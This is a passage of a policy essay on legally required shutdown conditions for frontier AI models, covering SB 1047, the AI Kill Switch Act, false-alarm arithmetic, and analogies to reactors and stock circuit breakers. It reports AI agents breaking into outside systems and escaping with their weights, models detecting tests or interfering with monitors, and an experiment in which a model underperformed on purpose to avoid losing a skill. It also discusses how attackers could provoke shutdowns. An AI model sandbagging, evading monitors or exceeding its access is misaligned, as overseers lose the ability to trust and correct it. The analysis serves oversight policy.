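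Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents, which may be better handled by watching and reacting. A shutdown condition has the same limitation, so it suits a break-in or a stolen file much better than a slow decline in the quality of medical advice.

### What staff and customers gain

If the conditions are written down, the person on duty knows they are allowed to act. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a security team shuts a model down while the chief executive is asleep. The team leader first consults the company's playbook and decides that no further authorisation is needed. Without a playbook, the team leader would have to either wake the chief executive or risk their job.

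Other businesses have given this sort of permission to far more junior people. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to halt production. Amazon later adopted the idea for customer service, where support staff can withdraw a product after reports of defects. Stopping a frontier model costs much more than stopping a production line, so few developers would give every engineer that power. They could, however, give it to a duty officer for a short list of events.

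Customers can put the conditions into their contracts. Service contracts often guarantee that a system will be available for a minimum share of the time or that the supplier will fix faults by a deadline. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to exempt extraordinary events from these guarantees, because developers could otherwise feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back too soon. They also recommend agreeing on refund terms before the model goes into service. A customer who knows what would lead to a shutdown can judge how likely one is and decide how much to spend on a backup.

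### When rivals carry on

A promise to stop is hardest to keep when competitors have not made the same promise. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting its policy. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" that would release a developer if someone ignoring the commitments came close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's current policy moves substantially toward such a clause.

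Self-interest may sometimes be enough to hold rivals back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, anywhere from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The result depends on how large that risk is:

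- if it is low, the firms race;
- if it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either, and the leader paces itself;
- in between, both racing and restraint can sustain themselves.

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a believable promise to stop might help bring about restraint. This is an inference, because the model doesn't include such a promise. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

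The model understates the cost of stopping. A firm that pauses keeps its existing capability and goes on earning from it, whereas a developer that fully shuts down an AI model earns nothing more from it. On the other hand, the firms in the model ignore any harm to the public, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they cared about it.

The argument about rivals is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If a developer shuts down a model because it has become too good at designing pathogens, a competitor may release an equally capable one a month later. But if the developer shuts down a model because its agents are breaking into other companies' computers, those break-ins end whatever competitors do.

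### Gaps in the list and limits that age

No list drawn up before training will include every danger, as the agents' message board at OpenAI showed. The usual answer is to add a general duty to act on serious dangers outside the list. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would in effect have done this. O'Brien and colleagues also want a procedure for stopping a model by hand when no preset threshold applies, and training that covers behaviour nobody has yet identified as a risk.

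This answer is only partly satisfactory, because outside the list the developer is back to using its judgment under pressure. Staff may also treat the list as complete and ignore a strange event because no condition mentions it. Recording the reasons for letting a serious alarm pass, as proposed earlier, would help with this. Karnofsky adds that preparations for known dangers often help with unknown ones, as strong protection for the weights is useful against many threats.

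Thresholds also go out of date. A score that looked alarming in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026, and a test can become useless once models have been trained on its answers. SB 1047's yearly review would have been rather slow for models that change every few months. But a developer that can revise a condition at any time could do so the week before the condition would require a shutdown.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple enough for everyone to notice a departure from them, and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that Congress could set economic rules that took effect only after two years. Two years would be far too long for AI, but a shorter delay of, say, 90 days could apply when a developer loosens a condition, while tighter conditions could take effect immediately. The developer could then still correct a badly drafted condition, but could not avoid a shutdown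 by loosening one during an incident.

### Reasons not to run the test

A condition based on a test result gives the developer a reason not to run the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new test would show its model is over the limit, and that a shutdown would cost $200 million. Running the test then has an expected cost of $10 million plus the price of the test. If nobody requires the test, skipping it has no immediate cost to the developer.

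*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that sell ordinary products and can pay to find out how dangerous they are. If the law makes a firm disclose whatever it finds, testing is worth less to the firm because it can no longer keep quiet about a bad result, and some firms choose not to test. Consumers may end up better or worse off than under voluntary disclosure, depending on how much testing is lost. A duty to shut a model down after a bad result is much harsher than a duty to disclose the result, so it would probably discourage testing more.

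Polinsky and Shavell say that requiring the test would solve the problem if regulators could control perfectly what firms investigate, but regulators don't know enough to do so. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A regulator writing tests for a new AI model would know far less about it than these regulators knew about bicycles.

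SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model before release and, where reasonably possible, to keep enough detail for others to repeat the tests. But it would have let developers choose the tests, so they could have chosen ones that were easy to pass. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies already design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible.

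A drafter could reverse the incentive to avoid testing by treating missing evidence as bad evidence. For example, a model with no valid test result from the past six months would count as over the limit. The developer would then have to test the model to keep it running. Someone other than the developer would still have to approve the test, or developers would look for the easiest one that qualified.

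Developers can also avoid knowledge of dangers by not writing them down. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), lawyers commonly warn companies against recording dangers, and companies have a reason to suppress such records unless the law requires them. A shutdown condition would strengthen that reason, because a memo from a worried engineer could become proof that the condition had been met. This is less of a problem for conditions that rely on automatic logs, provided the developer can't switch the logs off.

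AI models increasingly run tests themselves, so it also matters whether they avoid unwelcome evidence, as people sometimes do. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found almost no cases in which a model openly reasoned that it was better off not knowing. Models did skip safety evidence, but mainly because it was awkward to retrieve or would reduce their payoff. A developer could fix the retrieval problem fairly easily by putting the evidence where the model will see it.

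### Conditions that are never met

A developer can comply with a duty to state shutdown conditions by choosing conditions that will never be met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on whether they had a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fell short. None scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less.

Meta's promise to stop was clear, but it applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. If a competitor's model could give the same help, the condition wouldn't be met, however dangerous that help was. Unusually, xAI mentioned a full shutdown, but it wrote only that it "may temporarily" carry one out if risks were "material and unjustifiable," which doesn't commit the company to doing so.

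One way to detect conditions that are too strict is to test them against past events. A developer could be asked which recorded incidents would have led to a shutdown under its wording, and how often it expects to shut a model down. If it can't describe a single plausible event that would meet its condition, the condition is probably too strict. Passing this test wouldn't prove that a condition was well chosen, but the test would expose the emptiest ones before anyone relied on them.

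### How often an alarm would be wrong

There is also an honest reason to set conditions high, which is that most alarms about a rare danger are false. The following example uses invented figures. A model-week is one model running for one week. Suppose that:

- a serious danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 model-weeks;
- an alarm goes off in 95 percent of the dangerous weeks;
- it also goes off, wrongly, in 2 percent of the safe weeks.

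In 100,000 model-weeks there would be 100 dangerous weeks, and the alarm would catch 95 of them. It would also go off in 1,998 of the 99,900 safe weeks. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 percent, would be right, even though the alarm would catch 95 percent of dangerous weeks and go off in just 2 percent of safe ones.

Suppose a full shutdown costs $200 million, including customers' losses, and prevents all the harm if the danger is real. If a single alarm has a 4.5 percent chance of being right, shutting down in response is worthwhile on average only if the harm would exceed about $4.4 billion. If a shutdown prevented only half the harm, that threshold would double.

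A second check greatly changes the result. Suppose that after each alarm a separate team examines different evidence, and confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, so a confirmed alarm is right 46 percent of the time. Alternatively, the developer could respond to the first alarm with a partial measure, such as cutting off the agents' internet access, which might cost $5 million and prevent 60 percent of the harm.

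| Response | Chance that the danger is real | Cost of responding | Worthwhile if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown after one alarm | 4.5% | $200 million | $4.4 billion |
| Full shutdown after a separate second check | 46% | $200 million | $434 million |
| Full shutdown after a second check that repeats half of the false alarms | 7.9% | $200 million | $2.5 billion |
| Partial measure after one alarm | 4.5% | $5 million | $184 million |

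By this arithmetic, a threatened harm of $500 million, the figure in SB 1047's definition of critical harm, would justify a full shutdown after a good second check but not after one alarm. The check has to use different evidence, as the third row shows, because a second team that reads the same misleading log will usually make the same mistake.

The second check takes time and rejects about a tenth of the true alarms, so the responses work best together. The developer takes the partial measure at once, runs the second check while that measure is in force, and shuts the model down if the check confirms the danger. With these figures, one model would produce about one alarm a year and a real danger about once in 19 years. Shutting down for every alarm would cost about $218 million a year on average, while the combined approach would cost about $25 million.

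Whether one alarm justifies a full shutdown depends heavily on how common the danger is, which nobody knows. If the danger were present in 1 of 100 model-weeks, shutting down on one alarm would be worthwhile for a harm above about $620 million, but at 1 of 10,000 the harm would have to exceed $42 billion. The calculation can't set a threshold for a real model, but it shows that a single alarm is rarely enough for a full shutdown unless the danger is enormous or fairly common.

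It also leaves out who bears the losses. A developer bears much of the cost of stopping but perhaps only a small part of the harm from continuing. If it expected to pay the full $200 million and bear a tenth of any harm, it would wait until the harm exceeded $44 billion. This is another reason to set the threshold in advance and not leave it entirely to the developer.

O'Brien and colleagues also warn that staff who see too many false alarms will stop treating alarms as emergencies. They recommend a range of alerts and responses, with a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown. Several of the conditions discussed so far trigger only one response and could be improved this way.

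### The harm a shutdown does

The $200 million in the example doesn't show how much the harm varies between customers. For most, a shutdown means a bad week, but in a hospital or an electricity company it could kill people. Perez points out that even stopping an escalator can hurt people, because an unexpected halt may throw riders off balance.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take disruption to critical infrastructure into account, but the California Legislature didn't specify how that should affect a shutdown. A shutdown that left a power company's copy running would not have been full, but stopping that copy too might have caused such a disruption. The most workable reading is that the developer could delay parts of the shutdown while essential customers switched to another system, but a court might have read it differently.

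Keeping essential customers connected isn't always safe. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, somebody leaks a competitor's powerful model six months after a company puts its own into service. People use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the company's filters, and the company's model begins to give out dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but decides against it because the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts. It removes all access and helps customers move to less capable systems or human operators, starting with safety-critical customers.

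That decision depended on a fact about a competitor's model that nobody could have written into a condition beforehand. The company could, however, prepare the list of safety-critical customers and the systems they would move to. Customers may still neglect their backups, even if a contract requires them. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be wiser to limit the use of AI than to rely on a fallback.

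Drug trials combine a fixed rule with judgment. When a participant in a vaccine trial falls ill, the investigator must report it whether or not the vaccine seems to be the cause. The company or an independent safety board then decides whether to pause the trial. The board investigates and recommends whether to restart it, and regulators review the recommendation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. An AI developer could likewise fix in advance who must hear about an alarm and how soon, and leave the shutdown decision to a board. But the process would have to be much faster than in a drug trial, because software can do a lot of damage quickly. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour.

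### What reactors can teach

Nuclear power stations automate the decision to shut down a reactor so that it happens quickly. Sensors measure quantities such as the reactor's power and the pressure and temperature of its coolant. If a reading crosses a limit, the protection system drops control rods into the core without waiting for an operator to agree, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. Engineers call this a trip. They set the limits long in advance by calculating when the fuel would be damaged and leaving a margin for measurement error.

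Many reactors also guard against false alarms by requiring sensors to agree, for example two out of four. If each of four sensors were as accurate as the alarm in the example above and their errors were unrelated, false trips would fall from 2 percent of safe weeks to about 0.2 percent. The system would also catch more than 99.9 percent of the dangers, compared with 95 percent for one sensor. About 30 percent of the trips would then be justified, and a $200 million shutdown would be worthwhile if the harm it could prevent exceeded roughly $670 million.

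Developers could copy this arrangement, but they would probably gain less from it. Unlike four pressure gauges, which can fail for unrelated reasons, four AI monitors that read the same logs and were trained on much the same text will tend to miss the same things.

The larger difference is that a reactor's limits are based on physics. Physicists know how hot fuel can get before it melts, and that temperature doesn't change from year to year. Nobody can calculate the hacking score at which a model becomes too dangerous to run, and a new model may behave quite differently from the last one. A model may also detect a test and behave better during it, or interfere with the monitor, which a reactor can't do. The comparison works best for simple breaches. OpenAI's rule that a job stops once the model in training reaches the internet works much as a high pressure reading shuts down a reactor. Judgments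 such as whether humans are losing control of a model have no comparable measurement.

Operators must keep cooling a reactor after it trips, because the fuel initially still gives off about 6 or 7 percent of the heat it produced at full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. A developer that has shut down a model may likewise have to deal with payments the model had scheduled and systems it had altered.

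An automatic shutdown normally stops one reactor, and the electricity grid keeps enough capacity in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large power station. A full shutdown of an AI model stops every copy at once, for all its customers. Automatic shutdowns would be as tolerable for AI as they are for reactors only if those customers had similar backup capacity, and somebody would have to pay for it even though it would be idle most of the time.

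## Whether the law should compel publication

To plan backup capacity well, customers need to know what would lead a developer to shut its model down. Developers now decide how much of this to write down and how much to disclose. A law could require them to write down the conditions, publish them, file them with an official, or do all three.

### What SB 1047 would have shown the public

SB 1047 would have required a developer to publish its safety and security protocol "conspicuously" before training began and to send the attorney general the published version. The developer could have redacted a passage only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law keeps confidential. The attorney general could have read the full text on request, but that copy would have been exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist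 couldn't have obtained it from the state. The developer would have had to keep the full text, with the date of every change, for as long as the model was available and five years afterward.

The California Legislature left the first decision about redactions to the developer. A developer could have argued that a test threshold would help attackers and that the name of a monitoring tool was a trade secret. The public might then have learned that the company would shut the model down under some condition, but not what it would measure or what level would trigger the shutdown. The attorney general could have objected, but would first have needed a reason to ask for the full copy. SB 53 improves on this by requiring a developer that redacts its published framework to describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

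The timing was also weak, because a developer that materially changed its protocol had 30 days to publish the new version. It could have loosened a shutdown condition on 1 March, kept the model running when the old condition was met on 5 March, and told the public about the change on 31 March.

The June 2024 draft required the developer to give a new state division a copy of the protocol at the start and again within ten business days of any change, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The summary mentions no duty to publish. Legislators therefore seem to have replaced automatic filing with publication, though a law could easily require both.

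### What outsiders can do with the text

Outsiders already compare voluntary policies, which is good evidence that they would compare published conditions too. The grading of twelve developers described earlier relied on published text. Anthropic's critics could show that the company had weakened its promise because both versions were public.

It's less clear that comparison improves the policies. The twelve developers scored poorly on their policies for halting development, although they knew that people would read those policies. Publication helps readers find an empty shutdown condition, but somebody still has to make the developer replace it.

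A published condition can also make a broken promise easier to prove. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He had no shutdown statute to rely on, so he used older law. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has tested the allegations.

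Much of the case may depend on general assurances. Bonta's office says OpenAI told the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but lawyers could argue at length over what "strict" means. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is much easier to check. Outsiders can tell that staff probably missed the deadline in September because OpenAI published both the rule and the times. A law requiring developers to publish their shutdown conditions would give outsiders only the rule, so it would also need to require developers to report what happened.

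The suit also suggests that officials who have to request documents may get them slowly. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports, citing CyberScoop, that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. This is one side's account. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general a clearer right to one particular document, but an official who already has the full text doesn't need to argue about getting it.

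### Whether a common duty makes caution cheaper

A developer that publishes strict shutdown conditions while its rivals publish none gives customers a reason to go elsewhere. If the law requires every developer to publish, customers can see that the rivals' models may be shut down too, so the careful developer loses less business by being candid.

However, customers can also use the comparison to find the most lenient developer. Suppose one company expects its shutdown conditions to be met once in four years and another expects its conditions never to be met. A business that cares only about uninterrupted service will choose the second. A hospital or an insurer might choose the first, but nobody knows which kind of customer would matter more. A common duty to publish therefore protects careful developers reliably only if the law also sets a minimum standard for every developer's conditions.

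The evidence on this point is indirect. Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it thought that acting alone would put it behind careless rivals. This suggests that caution does put a developer at a disadvantage, or at least that a leading developer believes it does. Whether a legal duty to publish would reduce that disadvantage is still conjecture.

### Attackers who know the condition

Attackers could learn from a published condition how to cause a shutdown. The breakout condition drafted earlier is vulnerable because it covers sign-ins with unauthorised credentials, and a written notice from the system's owner counts as evidence. An attacker could set up a system, leave a working password where agents are likely to find it, and wait for one to sign in. Renting the server might cost a few hundred dollars, while a shutdown would cost $200 million at the figure used earlier. The attacker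 might even send a false notice without setting up a system, and do so late on a holiday, since the duty officer would have only four hours to disprove it.

A false notice is fairly easy to guard against. The condition could require a notice to include connection records that match the developer's own logs. The planted password is harder to guard against because the agent really would have used credentials it had no permission to use. In a sense the attacker would have found a genuine fault, since a better-behaved model wouldn't have used the password. But a single incident of this kind probably doesn't justify cutting off every customer. Starting with a partial measure, as suggested earlier, would give a second team time to find out whether the behaviour is widespread.

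Secrecy would provide limited protection, because an attacker doesn't need a published protocol to guess that a developer will react if its agents break into another company.

There is no well-documented case of anyone deliberately provoking a developer into a full shutdown, so this objection is conjecture. The closest evidence comes from the ShutdownMod experiment, in which false stop requests halted some agents. A company with staff and logs should be harder to fool.

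### Models that know the threshold

A published protocol would probably end up in the training data for later models. A model that learned that it would be shut down for completing more than half of a set of hacking tasks might complete slightly fewer than half.

Experiments suggest that models can do something like this. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test and access to a file explaining that the developer would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, scored 34 percent with this file and 99 percent with a version that gave it a reason to do well.

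The researchers put the threshold where the models would read it during the task, so the result doesn't show that a model would recall a threshold from its training and act on it. The models are also two years old. Still, there is more evidence for this objection than for the one about attackers.

One reply is to publish the type of test and keep the exact tasks and passing score in a confidential filing. This would help somewhat, although a model could infer that high scores on dangerous tasks have consequences without knowing the passing score. A better reply is to base fewer shutdown conditions on scores. A model can't avoid triggering a condition about unauthorised access by doing badly on a test. It could try to hide the access, but it would have the same reason to do so if the condition were secret.

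### What happened on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have published their shutdown conditions for decades. Under U.S. rules known as circuit breakers, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent limit halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the market did not fall 13 percent on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

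China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. The market reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour. Both times, the index fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening. They said it hadn't been the main cause of the fall but had produced a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards the limit.

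The magnet effect is a rush to trade before a known limit stops trading, which pushes the price toward that limit. Subrahmanyam described it in a theoretical paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile, and so makes the market more likely to reach the limit.

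Evidence from real markets is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), by Cho, Russell and colleagues, found that share prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange sped up as they approached their upper daily limit, with only weak evidence of the same at the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), by Abad and Pascual, found no such effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction, so traders had little reason to fear being locked in. China's limits were close together and the second ended trading for the day, which gave sellers a strong reason to hurry. How much this mattered is difficult to measure, because Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons.

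A similar rush could happen with an AI model. If customers learned that a model was close to a shutdown condition, they might hurry to finish their work, and their agents would then do the most when staff trusted the model least. This could happen only if people could see the condition approaching, as they might with a limit on total damage. A condition based on a single breach gives no warning. Customers also can't normally see how close a model is to a limit, whereas anyone can watch a share index. A developer could therefore publish its conditions without publishing how close the model is to meeting them.

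The exchanges' experience is less useful for judging the risk of sabotage, because moving the whole American market by 7 percent would take an enormous amount of money, while planting a password costs almost nothing. But the contrast between Spain and China supports making the first response short and mild, and leaving a wide gap between it and the full stop.

### Vague wording

If a developer can be sued for breaking a published promise, its lawyers will want the promise to be as loose as possible. xAI's noncommittal wording and Anthropic's replacement of fixed tests with written arguments are reasonable evidence for this concern. Bonta's suit against a company over its public assurances will probably make other companies more careful about the assurances they give.

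SB 1047 required wording that a third party could check, but had no process for approving it beforehand, so a court might have had to decide after an incident whether a condition was too vague. A law could instead set a strict default condition for any developer whose own wording couldn't be checked, which would give developers a reason to be precise. The law could also treat a small lapse more leniently if the developer reports it promptly than if it conceals it. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly makes voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines.

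### Small and open-weight developers

The common objection that SB 1047 would cost small companies too much doesn't fit its final text well, because a company that can spend $100 million on training one model can afford to write down its shutdown conditions. Testing a model and rehearsing a shutdown would cost more, but probably still little compared with training. The U.S. House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act has the same $100 million threshold, together with its revenue test. It exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and requires the Secretary to consider the burden on small businesses when updating who is covered.

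Small developers may have more reason to worry about later changes, since officials could revise some of these definitions. Legislators, however, have tended to loosen the requirements. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, the bill's supporters raised the revenue threshold for large developers and dropped an independent audit requirement to meet opponents' concerns.

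Developers that publish their weights can't stop downloaded copies, so their published shutdown conditions could mislead the public unless the text clearly states this limit. The duty to publish would be no heavier for these developers than for others, and might be lighter, because they control fewer of the copies.

### Different rules in different states

A developer can publish one document for all fifty states and add whatever each state requires. Shutdown conditions that differed by state would be harder to manage, because a full shutdown applies everywhere and the state with the strictest condition would in effect set the rule for the whole country.

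State reporting laws already differ, but no state yet requires developers to state shutdown conditions, so conflict between state requirements for those conditions is still a prediction. Rep. Ted Lieu has used that possibility to argue for a federal law, asking industry whether it would rather have one set of rules or fifty. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he would nonetheless reject a federal bill that barred states from setting stricter requirements.

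The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would probably prevent California from requiring developers to publish shutdown conditions, even though the clause is not about shutdown. Representative Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep state laws that protect people more and override weaker ones. This would let California go further, but would only partly solve the problem of conflicting conditions.

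### What people said about SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The Assembly committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and noted that they broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow.

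Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to the shutdown duty in an August 2024 opinion article in Fortune, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might switch off. The June draft gave some basis for this fear, because its definition of a full shutdown included "a covered model" without saying who had to control it. The final text added the words "controlled by a developer", which largely resolves the objection for downloaded copies. The objection still applies to a company that rents access to a model, but such a company already depends on the developer.

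In its letter to Newsom that month, Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. It particularly welcomed the duty to adopt a safety protocol and be honest with the public about it, since some companies had no such policy and others had been vague. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued in its own letter that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Neither company's main argument was about the conditions for a full shutdown.

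Newsom didn't single out the shutdown clause in his veto message either. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on size and cost, even though a smaller model used for sensitive work could be just as dangerous. He also warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", as CalMatters quotes it, but agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose panel concluded that the industry needed independent outside evaluation.

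Newsom accepted that developers should publish their safety frameworks when he signed SB 53 in 2025. He did not act on shutdown until September 2026, when he ordered a study of AI kill switches after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic and a public warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Wiener commended the governor and said the 2024 framework was still guiding policy. Others were less impressed. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy noted that SB 1047 had been more specific and had required safeguards before training, according to UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought the order showed that Newsom was paying attention to AI risks but did not intend radical restrictions.

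Newsom now also criticizes rules that companies write for themselves. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), he accuses President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to AI companies. SB 1047 would also have let developers write their own shutdown conditions.

### The argument over the AI Kill Switch Act

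*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, says the government had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June because nothing better existed. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown capability to the brakes that let a car go fast, and argues that customers will trust developers who have it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Connor Leahy of ControlAI also support the bill, though Leahy thinks superintelligent AI will require more. The announcement cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut these systems down. The bill's supporters chose that poll, and it didn't cover whether developers should publish their conditions for a shutdown.

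Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Thierer doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough and fears that officials would abuse it, particularly because AI systems carry speech. Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better, while Chinese developers remain outside American law. The prediction about competition isn't well supported so far, at least for shutdown, because companies earned the low scores described earlier after years without a legal minimum.

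A group of lawyers and technologists argues in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. Those are worthwhile, but a developer still needs some way to stop a model if those measures fail. The danger they describe is a reason to protect the switch, and perhaps to leave the details of how it works out of any published document.

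Some criticism of government shutdowns amounts to an argument for stated conditions. After the June directive, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein wrote that the United States had great power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

### Who should write the conditions

Developers know which logs exist, which tools their agents use and which events are routine. Officials who tried to write these details into a regulation would make mistakes, and engineers would change the systems before it took effect. But developers lose money when their shutdown conditions are met, so they have a reason to choose conditions that are unlikely to be met, and their voluntary policies reflect this.

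The law can combine these strengths if the state decides which kinds of event every developer must cover and each developer fills in the details. A sensible minimum might cover an agent's unauthorised access to outside systems, a model's escape with its own weights, and a loss of monitoring that affects every copy. The state would set time limits for deciding on a shutdown and for carrying it out. The developer would list its logs, locations and responsible staff, and could add stricter conditions. This would also answer part of Thierer's objection, since a minimum doesn't prevent developers from doing better.

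California's experts have proposed something close to this, and a proposed ballot initiative there would go further. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, companies would write protection plans covering dangers such as loss of human control, and a state commission would certify them each year against demonstrated best practices. The commission could also issue emergency orders.

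Certification would catch empty conditions before an incident, which SB 1047 would not have done reliably. But a company that had followed a certified plan could use the certificate as a defence, and officials might be reluctant to admit they had approved a bad plan. A year is also a long time between certifications. The state could reduce both problems by reserving the right to reopen a plan after any serious incident, at any company. California has passed laws to set standards for the outside verifiers who could help with certification, although CalMatters reports that the experts also want them to be licensed.

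Federal legislators have so far been more willing to describe how developers should shut a model down than when they should do so. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Those standards could include a template of shutdown conditions for developers to adopt, but the bill does not require one.

### How much to publish

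Full publication is best for customers and critics, and confidential filing is best for keeping thresholds away from attackers and models. SB 1047's redactions were a reasonable compromise in principle, but a law could specify in advance what a developer may hide. The seven parts of a condition do not all need the same protection:

| Part of the condition | Public copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What someone observes | The type of event | Readers can compare developers, and attackers could guess it anyway |
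| Threshold | Counts of breaches, but not test scores or alarm settings | A model or an attacker could stay just below a known score |
| Standard of evidence | The standard, but not which logs staff check | An attacker could fake or delete the logs |
| Who decides | The position, but not the person's name | Someone could threaten or impersonate the person |
| Time limits | In full | Outsiders can compare them with what happened |
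| Measure | In full | Customers need it to plan their backups |
| Terms for restarting | In full | Otherwise the developer could lower them under pressure |

The regulator would automatically receive the unpublished parts. Once a year, it could publicly confirm that the hidden thresholds exist and that at least one past incident would have met them. Readers would then know that real events could meet the shutdown condition, without learning the thresholds themselves.

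Unlike access on request, automatic filing would leave the regulator holding the thresholds and alarm settings for every frontier model in one place, which a foreign intelligence service would want to obtain. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, so it would be unwise to assume that a government office could keep such a collection safe. The regulator could instead read each full text at the developer's offices and keep only its hash, the short fingerprint described earlier. If the developer later changed a threshold without saying so, the hash of the new text would not match the one the regulator kept.
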